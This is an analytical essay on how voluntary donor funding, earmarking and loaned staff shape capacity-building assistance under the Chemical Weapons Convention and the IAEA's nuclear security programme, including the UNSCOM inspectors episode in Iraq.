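# Donor dependence and the durability of treaty capacity-building assistance

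## How treaty assistance is funded and delivered

Capacity-building assistance is the training, equipment, advice and money that a state receives so that it can carry out its treaty duties itself. Some states need it because arms control treaties impose much the same duties on every member, while members differ greatly in staff and money. A country with a large chemical industry and thousands of customs officers signs the same text as an island state whose treaty office may be one official with other work to do. Richer members fill part of the gap, directly or through the organisations that run the treaties. Much of this assistance is voluntary, so donors can direct it or stop it. Chemical and nuclear arms control have long faced questions about whether capacity built this way lasts and who decides what it is for. Any agreement that required states to verify rules on artificial intelligence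 would raise the same questions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example of how treaty assistance works. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, collects members' declarations, sends inspectors and runs courses.

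### What a member state has to do

Article VII, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers how members implement the Convention at home. Each member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the Convention forbids to states, pass criminal laws to enforce the ban, and extend those laws to its own nationals abroad. It must also designate or establish a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and other members, and must tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted. The article sets no minimum staff or budget for this office and does not specify which ministry should house it.

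The work is more demanding than the term "focal point" suggests. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) lists the state's duties. The state must file annual declarations on past and planned activities involving the chemicals and facilities the Convention covers, which means finding the relevant companies and checking their figures. It must receive OPCW inspectors, grant them privileges and immunities, and make sure the plants they visit are ready. It must also enforce controls on imports and exports of scheduled chemicals, the toxic substances and precursors on the Convention's lists. All of these duties need a legal basis. VERTIC, a London organisation that advises governments on treaty law, explains in *National Implementation Measures* that Article VI obliges members to regulate toxic chemicals anywhere under their jurisdiction or control, including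 in private industry.

A state with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare still needs legal definitions, controls on scheduled chemicals, penalties, a basis for regulations and a National Authority. The Authority coordinates customs, police, several ministries, laboratories and industry and seldom does all the work itself, so the capacity to implement the treaty is spread across offices that mostly have other priorities.

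OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2023* (2024) records that 68 members submitted their annual declarations on past industrial activities on time in 2023, against a target of 76. The figures for the previous two years were 66 and 67. The Secretariat reported no significant improvement, although it had sent reminders and provided software. Training might help, but the figures don't establish that a shortage of trained people caused the delays, which can have other causes, such as indifference.

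Article X gives members the right to request and receive help if someone uses or threatens to use chemical weapons against them, and requires each member to report every year on its protective programme. According to OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), 69 members reported in 2025, and 17 of them declared that they had no programme or measures in place. Members must also offer help to others in at least one of three ways: paying into a Voluntary Fund for Assistance, signing an agreement with the OPCW to supply help on demand, or declaring what they could provide. Only Iran and Peru have ever signed such an agreement. Forty-eight members have paid into the fund, which held EUR 1.68 million at the end of 2025.

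Article XI, on cooperation in peaceful chemistry, commits members to exchange chemicals, equipment and scientific information, and not to keep restrictions that would impede trade and development in the field. The Secretariat's mandate to provide technical assistance to members comes from Article VIII, as OPCW's *National Implementation Measures (Article VII)* (2015) notes.

The OPCW framework divides its advice into treaty obligations and "best practices". Passing a law, naming an Authority and filing declarations are obligations. Best practices include giving the national implementation plan enough money and staff, keeping a record of who has attended OPCW courses, and having procedures for passing on what they learned. The Convention requires a state to meet its obligations but gives it discretion over maintaining the funding, staff and knowledge needed to do so.

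### Kinds of money, and kinds of cost

An assessed contribution is the share of an organisation's regular budget that a member must pay by law. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register describes Canada's payment to the OPCW as "a legally binding obligation of membership". Even so, 32 members were in arrears when the OPCW adopted its 2026 budget.

Voluntary contributions, or extrabudgetary funding, are what a member chooses to give beyond that share. Donors often attach conditions, such as earmarking, which restricts a gift to a named activity, region or country. These restrictions can be narrow. The OPCW has separate trust funds for regional seminars, courses for National Authority personnel, the implementation of Article X, support to Libya, missions in Syria, and the purchase of gas chromatography-mass spectrometry systems, which laboratories use to separate and identify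 the chemicals in a sample. Two funds are named after their donors, the United States and the EU.

Donors can also contribute in kind. In 2025, member states provided the OPCW with video lectures, instructors, venues and the use of specialised facilities for its protection courses. A small donor can contribute a good deal this way, though the course then depends on the donor's experts being available.

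For recipients, the important distinction is between one-time purchases and recurrent costs, which include salaries, maintenance, calibration, software licences and retraining. A laboratory may receive a mass spectrometer for free, but it then has to pay for servicing, reference samples and a trained analyst. Handover is the point at which the recipient state starts both running and paying for what a donor built. Durability, which many sources call sustainability, means that the function is still performed to standard after outside support ends. A laboratory can keep its building, equipment and name without meeting this definition.

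### How much money there is

The OPCW's 2026–2027 budget decision (OPCW 2025) appropriates EUR 82.9 million for 2026, of which EUR 80.0 million comes from assessed contributions. Nearly all the rest is money carried over from 2023, largely late payments. Voluntary contributions are additional to this total.

Chapter 1 of the budget, for verification, gets EUR 33.2 million. Chapter 2 gets EUR 47.5 million under a heading that begins with "international cooperation", and anyone skimming the decision could take this for the assistance budget. Most of it pays for administration, management and meetings. The audited accounts in OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) separate the programmes for 2024:

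| Programme | Budget chapter | Spending in 2024 (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 1 | 11.6 |
| Inspections | 1 | 18.5 |
| International cooperation and assistance | 2 | 7.5 |
| Support to the policy-making organs | 2 | 5.8 |
| External relations | 2 | 2.5 |
| Executive management | 2 | 12.1 |
| Administration | 2 | 17.2 |
| Trust funds and special funds | outside the regular budget | 7.9 |

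The assistance programme spent EUR 7.45 million in 2024, up from 6.9 million in 2023. That was about a sixth of Chapter 2 and a tenth of regular budget spending. If the share stayed the same in 2026, the programme would receive a little under EUR 8 million, but this is an extrapolation. In 2024, EUR 3.4 million went on staff and 2.7 million on travel, which left little for equipment. The division between assistance and verification is not entirely strict, since the OPCW Laboratory, which belongs to the verification programme, held four training events for member states in 2023.

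The additional voluntary funding for assistance is harder to estimate. Donors contributed EUR 13.2 million to the OPCW in 2024, 15% of its revenue and up from EUR 10.9 million the year before, but this covers every purpose, including missions in Syria, building security and a new research and training centre outside The Hague. The trust and special funds together spent EUR 7.9 million in 2024, so voluntary cash spending on assistance cannot have exceeded that amount and was probably well below it. Even so, donations could plausibly pay for a sizeable part of all OPCW training, and for more of its equipment than the regular budget does.

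Voluntary funding also varies from year to year. In 2024, donations rose while spending from the trust and special funds fell by about EUR 3 million, because the OPCW records many donations when they arrive and may spend them years later.

This funding pays for a modest amount of training. The OPCW ran 55 protection activities for just over 1,100 people in 2025. OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) reports 35 programmes with 882 participants from 122 countries in the year to August 2025. Excluding the Article VII courses, that is roughly ten people per member state per year, few enough that the departure of one trained official is a noticeable loss.

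In the 2026–2027 decision, however, members noted that the OPCW had moved unspent funds out of the assistance programme in some past years. They called for more prompt delivery and a gradual shift of core programmes into the regular budget. OPCW (2021), the decision on the 2022–2023 budget, had already noted several such transfers.

### From a pledge to a working function

The OPCW offers a course that trains customs officers to teach their colleagues the Convention's rules on chemical transfers. The version described below is a composite, because OPCW papers document each step for one programme or another but not every step for a single course.

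Assistance begins when a donor government pledges money for a particular purpose, and often for a particular region. In the year to August 2025, for instance, the United Kingdom was funding work on analytical laboratories in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean, and China, Germany, South Korea and the EU were supporting courses on chemical safety and security. Assistance can fail at this first stage if the donor's purpose doesn't match what the customs service lacks. The Secretariat does try to find out what members need. Its 2024 assessment for chemical safety and security drew on input from 50 of them, about a quarter of the membership.

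The donor and the Secretariat then agree on terms, which can be tight. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/259* (2015), an older example, set aside EUR 2,528,069 for specified projects and had the Secretariat carry them out under the "responsibility and the control" of the EU's foreign policy chief, with the European Commission supervising the spending. Such agreements also have end dates, and activities overrun them. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the OPCW asked in March 2026 to extend a 2024 funding decision to September 2027 at no extra cost, so that it could finish the work promised under it. That money was for missions and investigations, but a training project under a dated agreement faces the same risk of running out of time to use its funds.

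The Secretariat then needs a host, instructors and its own staff to deliver the assistance, and any of these can be unavailable. In 2023 the OPCW Laboratory postponed a training event for member states because the staff who would have run it were busy with the Laboratory's move to a new building.

Participants are selected at about the same time. The Secretariat circulates a call for nominations, and governments put names forward. CBW Events' *Documents published in August 2026* (2026), a catalogue of papers on chemical and biological weapons, includes one such call for a protection course in Rio de Janeiro. In its framework, the OPCW urges governments to pick the most relevant candidates, which suggests that they don't always do so. A week abroad is attractive, so the place may go to an official who doesn't handle chemical shipments.

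Training one officer to teach others can extend the benefit of a single course place to a whole customs post, but the effort then depends on that officer staying and having time to teach. The officer also needs legal power to stop a consignment. According to the framework, enforcing the transfer rules requires national legislation and working cooperation between agencies. Where parliament has not passed the law, even an excellent course may change nothing at the port. The OPCW's Influential Visitors Programme is meant to address this problem in states where a draft law has stalled for lack of political momentum.

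In the last step, customs records of scheduled chemicals have to reach the National Authority, someone there has to compare them with what the companies reported, and the result has to go to The Hague on time. This work is routine, but the donor's pledge has produced a working function only when it happens every year without the donor. That depends on covering recurrent costs, and an unpaid salary or a lapsed licence can undo the work long after the course was recorded as a success.

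### Three claims about this system

Donors have the most say when they pledge money and agree its terms, before the recipient's officials are involved. Funds earmarked by theme and region are consistent with the claim that programmes follow donors' priorities, but they would also appear if donors were paying for what recipients had requested. Ukraine, for example, requested help with chemical protection, and donors' contributions to the Article X trust fund paid for courses and equipment. Showing that donors steer programmes would require cases where recipients wanted something else, or where donors shaped the use of their funds beyond what the members had agreed together.

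Programmes fade when the funding ends, and how exposed they are depends on who pays the recurrent costs. The OPCW's regular budget paid 98% of the organisation's staff costs in 2024, so losing a donor would probably affect courses, contractors and equipment well before the core training staff in The Hague. The recipient ministry may have no such protection. A programme can also close without loss if the state has taken over the function, so durability is best judged by conditions a few years after handover.

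Ministries can lose the staff they nominate for training. The OPCW's best-known course, the Associate Programme, gives chemists and engineers about nine weeks of training, including a placement in industry. It has enrolled 639 people in 26 rounds. The OPCW reports that graduates go on to advise their National Authorities and that a number have joined its Secretariat. The Convention still benefits from the expertise of those who move to The Hague, but the ministries that nominated them have to find replacements.

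## How donors' money and staff shape what gets built

The OPCW pays nearly all its staff from its regular budget, so donors mostly influence its courses and equipment. By contrast, voluntary contributions fund most of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s nuclear security programme and pay many of the people who work on it. That makes it a good case for examining whether donors steer a programme beyond what its members agreed together.

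Nuclear security means preventing and detecting theft, sabotage and smuggling involving nuclear and other radioactive material. It is separate from safeguards, the inspections the IAEA uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under its security programme, and only when a state asks, the IAEA writes guidance, trains guards and regulators, lends radiation detectors and sends experts to review the country's arrangements.

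### Why the programme depends on gifts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IAEA expanded its security work. Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* describes four options for funding it. The IAEA could have required members to pay, through either the regular budget or a special fund with assessed shares, or it could have asked for voluntary contributions, with or without a suggested amount for each country. It chose the least binding option, and in March 2002 the Director General established a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund with no suggested amounts. Some expected that assessed funding would eventually have to follow, but members have never agreed to it.

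The fullest outside account of this reliance on donors is *Nuclear Security* (2019), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. In 2018 the IAEA's Division of Nuclear Security had about $6.9 million from the regular budget and was looking to donors for another $25.2 million. GAO put the voluntary share at 78%. For the IAEA as a whole, the share that year was about 19%, excluding the separate technical cooperation fund, which helps developing countries use nuclear technology.

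Part of the reason is that some members don't want the regular budget for nuclear security to grow much. Officials and experts interviewed by GAO gave several explanations. The IAEA's Statute doesn't mention nuclear security, and some governments want to limit the work to core tasks such as guarding facilities and leave out newer ones such as cybersecurity. Others fear that security rules will become a barrier to their civilian nuclear programmes, or that the work will take money from technical cooperation. Frustration over slow nuclear disarmament also affects the budget talks. Some states that the United States and its partners did not invite to the 2010–2016 Nuclear Security Summits object to the IAEA carrying out an agenda that about 50 countries had set. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), summit pledges led to consistent increases in the security office's funding, and the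 office also rose in status.

These interviews covered 20 experts and officials from 12 member states, and GAO warns that the states don't represent the whole membership. Still, Iran's position in September 2026 was close to what GAO had heard seven years earlier. In a statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, Iran (2026) said that responsibility for nuclear security "rests exclusively with each State" and that security concerns about small modular reactors must not become preconditions for peaceful nuclear work. It also said that the IAEA must assist states that ask for help, so it was not rejecting assistance itself.

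Opposition to the security programme is only part of the explanation, because the programme's supporters have also held down the regular budget. GAO notes that US policy since 1981 has called for zero net growth in the programmes of every international organisation. The United States was therefore arguing for more regular-budget money for nuclear security while wanting to keep the total flat. A government that limits the shared budget and then gives separately has more say over how each dollar it provides is spent. GAO doesn't allege that this was the motive, and the zero-growth policy also applied to organisations in which the United States had no such interest, but donors gain this influence whatever their motive.

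### Choosing which requests to fund

A state that wants substantial help can ask the IAEA for what was known in 2019 as an Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plan. Officials from the state and the IAEA jointly review the country's laws, facilities, border controls and training, agree on what is missing, and list the work for the IAEA or outside donors to take on. Because the recipient helps write the plan, this process could in principle keep donors' preferences out.

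Problems arise when the plans add up to more work than the IAEA can afford. Its four-year Nuclear Security Plan required the division to carry out activities in order of priority but included no method for setting that order. The two-year budget gave two criteria, but they were so broad that 12 of the division's 13 projects met at least one. Officials told GAO that they didn't rank activities because member states disagreed about priorities. They responded to requests as they came in, as far as resources and the conditions on the money allowed.

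If nobody ranks the requests, the available funding largely determines which ones go ahead. Suppose ten states ask for help, four with detectors at border crossings and six with drafting regulations, and the only money available is for detectors. The four border projects go ahead and the six drafting projects wait. The donor has decided the mix of projects, even though every project the IAEA carries out began with a recipient's request.

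The IAEA makes it easy for donors to choose among existing projects. According to *How to Contribute*, the agency encourages governments to consult its staff before making a formal pledge and will give them, on request, a list of selected projects that need outside money. Its technical cooperation programme has a similar list of approved but unfunded projects, which the IAEA calls "footnote-a/" projects. Choosing from such a list limits donors' steering considerably, because they can't invent a need that no recipient has, but they can still pass over the dull projects year after year.

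### Earmarking by activity, theme and country

Most donors to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund earmark their money for specific activities. In its annual review of nuclear security for 2025, the IAEA reported that it could use only 9% of the contributions it received in 2024 (EUR 3.9 million) wherever needed in its approved programme, compared with 8% (EUR 2 million) in 2023.

The same review gives the fund's budget allotment for each year and the rate at which the IAEA spent it. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for actual spending:

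| Year | Allotment (EUR million) | Spending as a share of allotment | Implied spending (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | 16% | 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | 107% | 25 |
| 2022 | 20 | 135% | 27 |
| 2023 | 48 | 67% | 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 116% | 33 |

The allotments vary widely from year to year, which fits the usual complaint that voluntary money is unpredictable. But spending rose every year from a low point in the pandemic, because the IAEA carries money over. At the end of 2024 it held EUR 67 million in reserve, about two years' spending at the 2024 rate.

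The programme was not short of cash overall, but it had a list of projects it couldn't pay for. The IAEA had presented all of them to donors, and says it could not use existing contributions for them because of the conditions attached. I give this more weight than any other evidence in the case because it shows earmarks keeping unspent money from projects that needed it. However, some of the EUR 67 million reserve was presumably waiting for activities already scheduled for 2025, so not all of it would have been free even without earmarks.

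A recent Canadian grant shows how specific an earmark can be. Global Affairs Canada's *Protecting nuclear materials and facilities and deterring cyberattacks* (2026) describes a contribution of C$4.65 million to the Nuclear Security Fund, running from March 2026 to July 2028. The money is for at least six meetings of a working group on small modular reactors, a conference on transporting radioactive material, and a conference on computer security. The grant will help produce guidance and meetings, but the IAEA can't move the money to a regulator that needs inspectors.

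Members have disagreed about two of Canada's three topics. Some states told GAO that the IAEA should stay out of cybersecurity, and Iran's complaint was about small modular reactors. But Canada did not bypass the members. In its security report for 2025, the IAEA (2025) ties both its computer security courses and the conference to paragraphs of a resolution adopted by its General Conference, where all members sit. Canada chose which part of an agreed programme to pay for. Whether that counts as steering depends on whether the members agreed only on what work was permitted or also on the balance between its parts, and they never settled the balance.

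Donors also seem to like funding buildings. The IAEA attributes the large 2023 allotment partly to donors' interest in its Nuclear Security Training and Demonstration Centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), the centre hosted more than half of the IAEA's international training events on nuclear security in 2025. Money that donors give for a building therefore affects where and how people train for years afterwards. The centre may well be an excellent place to learn, but it also has to be staffed and maintained.

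Earmarking by country is harder to trace in the published figures. GAO reported in 2013 that donors often designated money for projects in certain countries, and the EU's latest allocation of EUR 7.2 million names Ukraine, alongside capacity building worldwide and a fellowship programme for women in the nuclear field. Ukraine needs the help on any reasonable ranking, so an independent assessment of need would probably have led to the same choice. Such cases therefore provide little evidence about whether donors steer assistance. A country with the same needs that matters less to donors would be a better test.

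### The EU's decisions on the OPCW

Some of the EU's Council decisions in support of the OPCW are much broader than others. The 2015 decision paid for national implementation, preparedness for chemical attacks, cooperation in peaceful chemistry, keeping up with science, and persuading the remaining states to join the Convention. In 2017, a narrower decision paid for work to clean up a former chemical weapons storage site in Libya, and in 2021 another paid for the OPCW's own cybersecurity. The 2024 decision paid for missions and investigations.

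Several EU decisions dealt only with security, while peaceful chemistry was one item in a mixed package. This is partly because the EU adopts these decisions under its common foreign and security policy, to carry out its strategy against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Canada's grant to the IAEA came from a programme with a similar aim, the Weapon Threat Reduction Program. A course in industrial chemistry for its own sake would be hard to fund under either, however many members wanted it. This can happen without any official disregarding recipients, because the donor's finance ministry has already decided what the money is for.

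It's much harder to say whether recipients lost something they wanted more. The laboratory support and the chemical safety and security courses that donors fund at the OPCW serve both security and development. A laboratory that can identify a nerve agent can also test pesticides, and a plant manager who learns to secure a chlorine tank runs a safer plant. The OPCW's 2024 needs assessment was about safety and security, so members had little occasion to request anything else.

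A proper test of donors' influence would compare, topic by topic, what members requested with what donors agreed to fund, including the requests they turned down. The OPCW's reports mostly describe activities that took place, so they leave out courses that nobody funded. The EU's funding leans towards security and is likely to keep doing so because of its legal basis. But a recipient with no chemical industry might rank preparedness for an attack above help with peaceful chemistry, and the EU's preference would then suit it well.

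### Conditions and reporting

Once a donor has chosen a purpose, it can set conditions on how the organisation spends the money and accounts for it. IAEA officials told GAO that voluntary contributions could pay only for direct assistance to states and not for support costs. The division therefore planned its activities around what each contribution allowed, although it would have preferred to plan around the needs of the whole programme. US officials replied that the division could do more to help itself, for instance by bringing donors plans for longer-term needs. Both sides have an interest in this dispute, since secretariats want fewer conditions on their funding and donors don't want their conditions blamed for the problem.

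Reporting takes up staff time and also affects whom the staff answer to. In 2019 the division wrote a separate report for each donor, except the United States, for which it wrote three, one for each contributing agency. It didn't share these with other countries. Several of its staff had to work on donor reporting. The IAEA has since added meetings and software. Its *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund* mentions regular coordination meetings for donors and an online dashboard for each one. In 2024 the IAEA shared these dashboards with 17 donors. Recipients seem to have no equivalent that would show them how their requests fared against everyone else's, since the IAEA doesn't advertise one.

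Despite all this reporting, some foreign diplomats complained to GAO that they couldn't tell how the division was using their contributions. US officials wanted to know what the activities had achieved, but this was difficult to show because the programme's performance measures had no baselines or targets. A donor may be able to insist on a workshop about computer security in a given region and still have very little idea whether it changed anything.

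The IAEA's founding Statute, as reproduced in IAEA (2026), forbids the agency to make its help to members subject to political, economic, military or other conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. The IAEA could not, for example, offer detectors in return for a vote at the United Nations. But the clause does not oblige a donor to pay for detectors in a country it dislikes.

### Paying for posts and lending people

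Voluntary money also pays salaries, so donors can shape a programme even without choosing its projects. Posts funded this way generally start with a two- or three-year term. IAEA officials told GAO that staff in these posts tend to look for more secure jobs elsewhere in the agency, so the division has trouble keeping experience. Several experts thought that project-by-project funding had also pushed the work towards short-term activities at the expense of follow-up. The officials disputed the point about follow-up but agreed that the division couldn't rely on voluntary money for ever.

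Turning donor-supported posts into regular ones is difficult even where members are willing. Mayhew and Kirsten report that the IAEA's Director General has capped staff costs at 75% of the regular budget since 2022. If the agency needs another specialist in, say, research reactor security, a donor's offer to supply one will look attractive.

A cost-free expert is a specialist who works inside an international organisation while a member state bears the cost. The organisation gets skills it might not be able to hire, and a good expert may leave behind a method or training course that others go on using. But the donor's offer can determine which jobs exist. IAEA officials told GAO that donors sometimes used contributions to create posts for their own people that didn't match the division's needs. An expert paid by a government that cares about border detection will probably do useful work in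 that area, and states that ask for help will find a lot of border detection assistance on offer.

The IAEA must pay for safeguards inspections from its regular budget, so that no state can suspect that an inspection serves a donor's interests. Voluntary money may support related work, such as training and research on safeguards technology. In 2023, 23 member states or groups of states had programmes to provide this support. They usually earmark their money too, but often for needs that the IAEA has already set out in published plans. Nuclear security has no comparable rule on what donors may finance.

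Equipment works in much the same way as staff. The IAEA said in its security report for 2025 that it maintained a pool of about 1,590 detection and monitoring instruments and had lent 428 of them to five states. A loan suits a state that needs detectors for a short event, such as a football tournament, because the IAEA remains responsible for maintaining them. Gifts of equipment can also influence what states buy later. Companies and other non-governmental donors have pledged specialised instruments to the Seibersdorf centre, and officials who train on one maker's instrument may well buy it for use at home. The IAEA vets offers from industry before it accepts them, which suggests that it sees this risk.

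### What changed after 2019

GAO made five recommendations to the US State Department, which represents the United States at the IAEA, including working with the agency on guidelines for setting priorities and on ways to stabilise funding. The State Department agreed to all five. In 2013, by contrast, it accepted that voluntary funding was unpredictable and often conditional but disagreed with a recommendation to assess whether relying on it so heavily was enough, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Studies IAEA Nuclear Security Funds*.

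The web page for GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2019) now lists all five recommendations as closed and implemented. For the recommendation on funding, GAO relied partly on documents that the State Department supplied in May 2024 about its lobbying for a stable budget and the IAEA's efforts to find more donors. GAO also relied on the IAEA's decision to pay for more of the division's staff from the regular budget. That decision is a real improvement, although GAO gives no figure for it.

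GAO had asked for detailed guidelines on priorities, developed through the Board of Governors. The US State Department instead urged the IAEA to combine donors' areas of emphasis, members' requests and the support plans into "a set of imputed priorities". It also reported that some donors had begun to discuss priorities with the IAEA in informal meetings, which it thought more likely to produce good results than negotiation in the Board. The department told GAO that a cost-free expert would help with planning and priorities across the programme, and in September 2022 it placed one in the division, with tasks that included improving performance measures.

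The State Department may be right that the Board could never have agreed on a ranking. But a donor responded to the programme's lack of priorities by holding more meetings among donors and paying for one of the experts who would work on priorities. Any recipient worried about donors steering the programme would notice this, even if that expert was scrupulously fair.

Funding has changed less than the closed recommendations might suggest. In 2024, donors still earmarked more than 90% of their contributions for specific activities. In March 2026, the European Union told the Board that a significant shortfall remained in some parts of the security programme and that this trend "must be reversed urgently". The EU, which has given the programme nearly EUR 67 million since 2003, proposed that other donors give more.

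### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The best-known problem with donated staff arose in weapons inspection, where the stakes are higher than in training. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had to start almost immediately and had few specialists of its own, so governments lent it weapons experts and kept paying most of them. Governments also lent it aircraft, including an American U-2 for high-altitude photography, and gave it intelligence about where to look.

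Working this way, UNSCOM's inspectors oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and, in 1995, pressed Iraq into admitting that it had produced biological agents. Ordinary UN recruitment could hardly have supplied such inspectors within weeks.

The arrangement also gave many inspectors a second employer. For years, Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. Outsiders had reason to discount the charge, since Iraq was hiding weapons work from the inspectors, but in early 1999 American newspapers reported that it was partly true. Barton Gellman wrote in *The Washington Post* that US intelligence services had used people and equipment placed with the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. His account relied heavily on unnamed officials. By then, the inspectors had left Iraq ahead of American and British air strikes in December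 1998, and the Security Council was already deeply split over what should follow. The spying reports gave UNSCOM's critics on the Council a strong argument for replacing it, and its inspectors never went back.

In December 1999, by resolution 1284, the Council set up a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution required that its staff be regarded as international civil servants under the article of the UN Charter that forbids them to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC hired its staff on UN contracts, drew them from many more countries and trained them itself. Iraqi oil revenue under UN control paid for its work. Hans Blix, who led it, describes in *Disarming Iraq* (2004) a rule that governments could pass intelligence to the inspectors, but the inspectors would not collect it for governments in return.

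UNMOVIC still depended on donors for national intelligence and, in early 2003, for American U-2 flights. Unlike UNSCOM, it had more than two years to recruit and train staff, because Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002. A new organisation that had to begin inspecting in its first month would face the same temptation to borrow staff that UNSCOM did.

The lesson applies only in part to assistance, because an adviser who helps a country protect a reactor isn't searching for hidden weapons. But the adviser does learn where the reactor's security is weak. IAEA officials told GAO that member states were hesitant to share information about their security weaknesses. Iran alleged in its September 2026 statement that past breaches of confidentiality had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear facilities, though it offered no evidence there. A government that believes the allegation will still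 be unwilling to show its plans to someone paid by another country, and will receive worse help as a result.

### What research on earmarking has found

Most quantitative research on earmarked funding deals with development banks and UN aid agencies, which have enough projects to compare, and little of it concerns arms control. Three studies, one archival and two statistical, are relevant to the cases above.

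*Transforming International Institutions* (2023), by the political scientist Erin Graham, uses archives to trace how the UN's funding rules changed. The UN's early technical assistance programme barred donors from tying their contributions to particular projects or recipients. From the 1960s the UN loosened such rules in steps that many of those involved considered minor. Over the following decades, decisions that governing bodies used to make moved into agreements between a secretariat and a single donor. The Nuclear Security Fund fits this pattern because the Board approves the overall plan, but much of what the money goes to is decided afterwards, contribution by contribution.

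In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg compared World Bank projects with different shares of earmarked money, then checked the pattern against projects from other organisations. Projects with a larger earmarked share cost more to supervise and received lower performance ratings. The researchers attribute this to the extra administration that donors require, which matches what IAEA staff told GAO about reporting. The finding is a correlation, and donors may earmark money for projects that are already difficult. The study also measures how well projects were carried out, and a well-run project can still meet a need that is a low priority for the recipient.

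In *Mandate or Donors?* (2021), Svanhildur Thorvaldsdottir, Ronny Patz and Klaus Goetz studied whether donors pull an organisation away from its purpose, using the UN refugee agency's spending in each country from 1967 to 2016. The agency depends almost entirely on voluntary money. If donors had captured it, spending should have followed their political and economic interests more than the number of refugees. The agency mostly spent money where its mandate suggested. Donors' interests had a limited effect, which was most pronounced in prominent refugee crises within Europe.

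Refugees are easier to count than weaknesses in nuclear security, so outsiders can see when the refugee agency neglects a country. The IAEA treats the details of its support plans as sensitive, and a donor who ignored an urgent nuclear security need would attract less notice. I therefore doubt that the reassuring result for the refugee agency fully applies to the IAEA.

### How much of this is distortion

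Defenders of voluntary funding can argue that without it, the assistance might not happen at all. The zero-growth rule doesn't apply to gifts, and members who dislike the security programme can't veto them. Without the Nuclear Security Fund, the division would have had about a fifth of its money in 2018. A state that receives a course on protecting a research reactor benefits from it even if the overall programme is unbalanced.

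This is a good argument for accepting voluntary money but a weaker one for accepting earmarks, because a donor could give the same sum and leave the IAEA free to decide how to use it, as a few do. The usual answer is that legislatures and finance ministries won't approve money without a stated purpose, and the budget lines that Canada and the EU draw on suggest that this is at least partly true. The case for tolerating earmarks depends largely on how much donors would cut if they had to give without conditions, and that amount is unknown.

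Recipients' requests also matter. Spending on the Nuclear Security Fund's programme rose in 2024 by more than 60% for education and training and by almost half for nuclear forensics, the analysis of seized material to find out where it came from. In its review, the IAEA says these increases reflected priorities that members had identified in their support plans. If so, the extra money went to work that recipients wanted. But the IAEA was describing its own performance to the governments that pay for it, and the same review lists member priorities that went unfunded because of donors' conditions.

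Donors are also a varied group. The fund had 38 in 2024, including China, Pakistan, the United States and the EU, and Russia had contributed in 2023. Nearly half of the events in 2024 had more than one source of money, up from 31% in 2023. A government that pays for only a third of a course will find it harder to shape it to its own purposes. Co-funding does less to counter preferences that most donors share, such as paying for conferences and new buildings rather than the salaries of another government's inspectors.

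## What happens when contributions stop

An international organisation usually approves its budget before it has the money. For 2026 the OPCW was relying on its members for EUR 80 million of its EUR 83 million budget. The Director-General bills each government, and members have urged one another to pay within 30 days. Many pay late, but the OPCW has to pay its staff every month.

A late payment does little harm at first, because the OPCW can draw on a reserve called the Working Capital Fund. Members set the fund's target at EUR 8–9 million for 2026 and 2027. At the average rate of spending, EUR 8 million lasts about five weeks. The OPCW was already using the fund regularly before 2026. In their budget decision, members noted that it relied on the fund to cover cash shortfalls and asked for smaller withdrawals in future.

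Once the reserve is gone, managers need to cut spending that they can stop within weeks. Salaries are hard to cut that quickly. OPCW staff hold fixed-term contracts, and ending one early means giving notice, paying compensation and losing an inspector or trainer the organisation will need again when the money arrives. A course two months away is much easier to cancel because nobody has bought the plane tickets yet. Training can therefore be among the first things cut, even if everyone involved thinks it is important.

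The OPCW would save very little by cancelling travel for its assistance programme, and it would still be paying trainers who had nobody to teach. The programme spent EUR 2.7 million on travel in 2024, so cancelling a typical month of travel would save about EUR 225,000. Cancelling a full year would save roughly 3% of the organisation's budget.

### When the money arrives too late

A government that pays its OPCW contribution in December has met its obligation, but the money comes too late to run a course cancelled in October. The OPCW ended 2022 with a surplus of EUR 6.9 million, which it attributes mainly to contributions that arrived after the year they were meant for (OPCW, 2024). The surplus for 2023 was EUR 3.4 million. In their latest budget decision, members avoided the official term "cash surplus" because it can mislead people about where the money came from.

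Members then put about half of the 2023 money into cybersecurity and the physical security of the OPCW's buildings, EUR 0.4 million into a new special fund for Syria, and the rest into the general budgets for 2026 and 2027. National Authorities whose planned courses had not taken place in 2023 had no special claim to any of it.

The United Nations had a worse version of this problem. A 75-year-old rule required it to credit unspent funds to its members at the end of each budget period, even when the funds were unspent because members had never paid them. Governments in arrears got the credits too. In June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns only money it has. According to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the old rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January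 2027, equal to about 13% of the 2026 budget. He still expected the UN to run out of cash for its regular budget by the end of August unless more governments paid.

### The OPCW crisis of 2026

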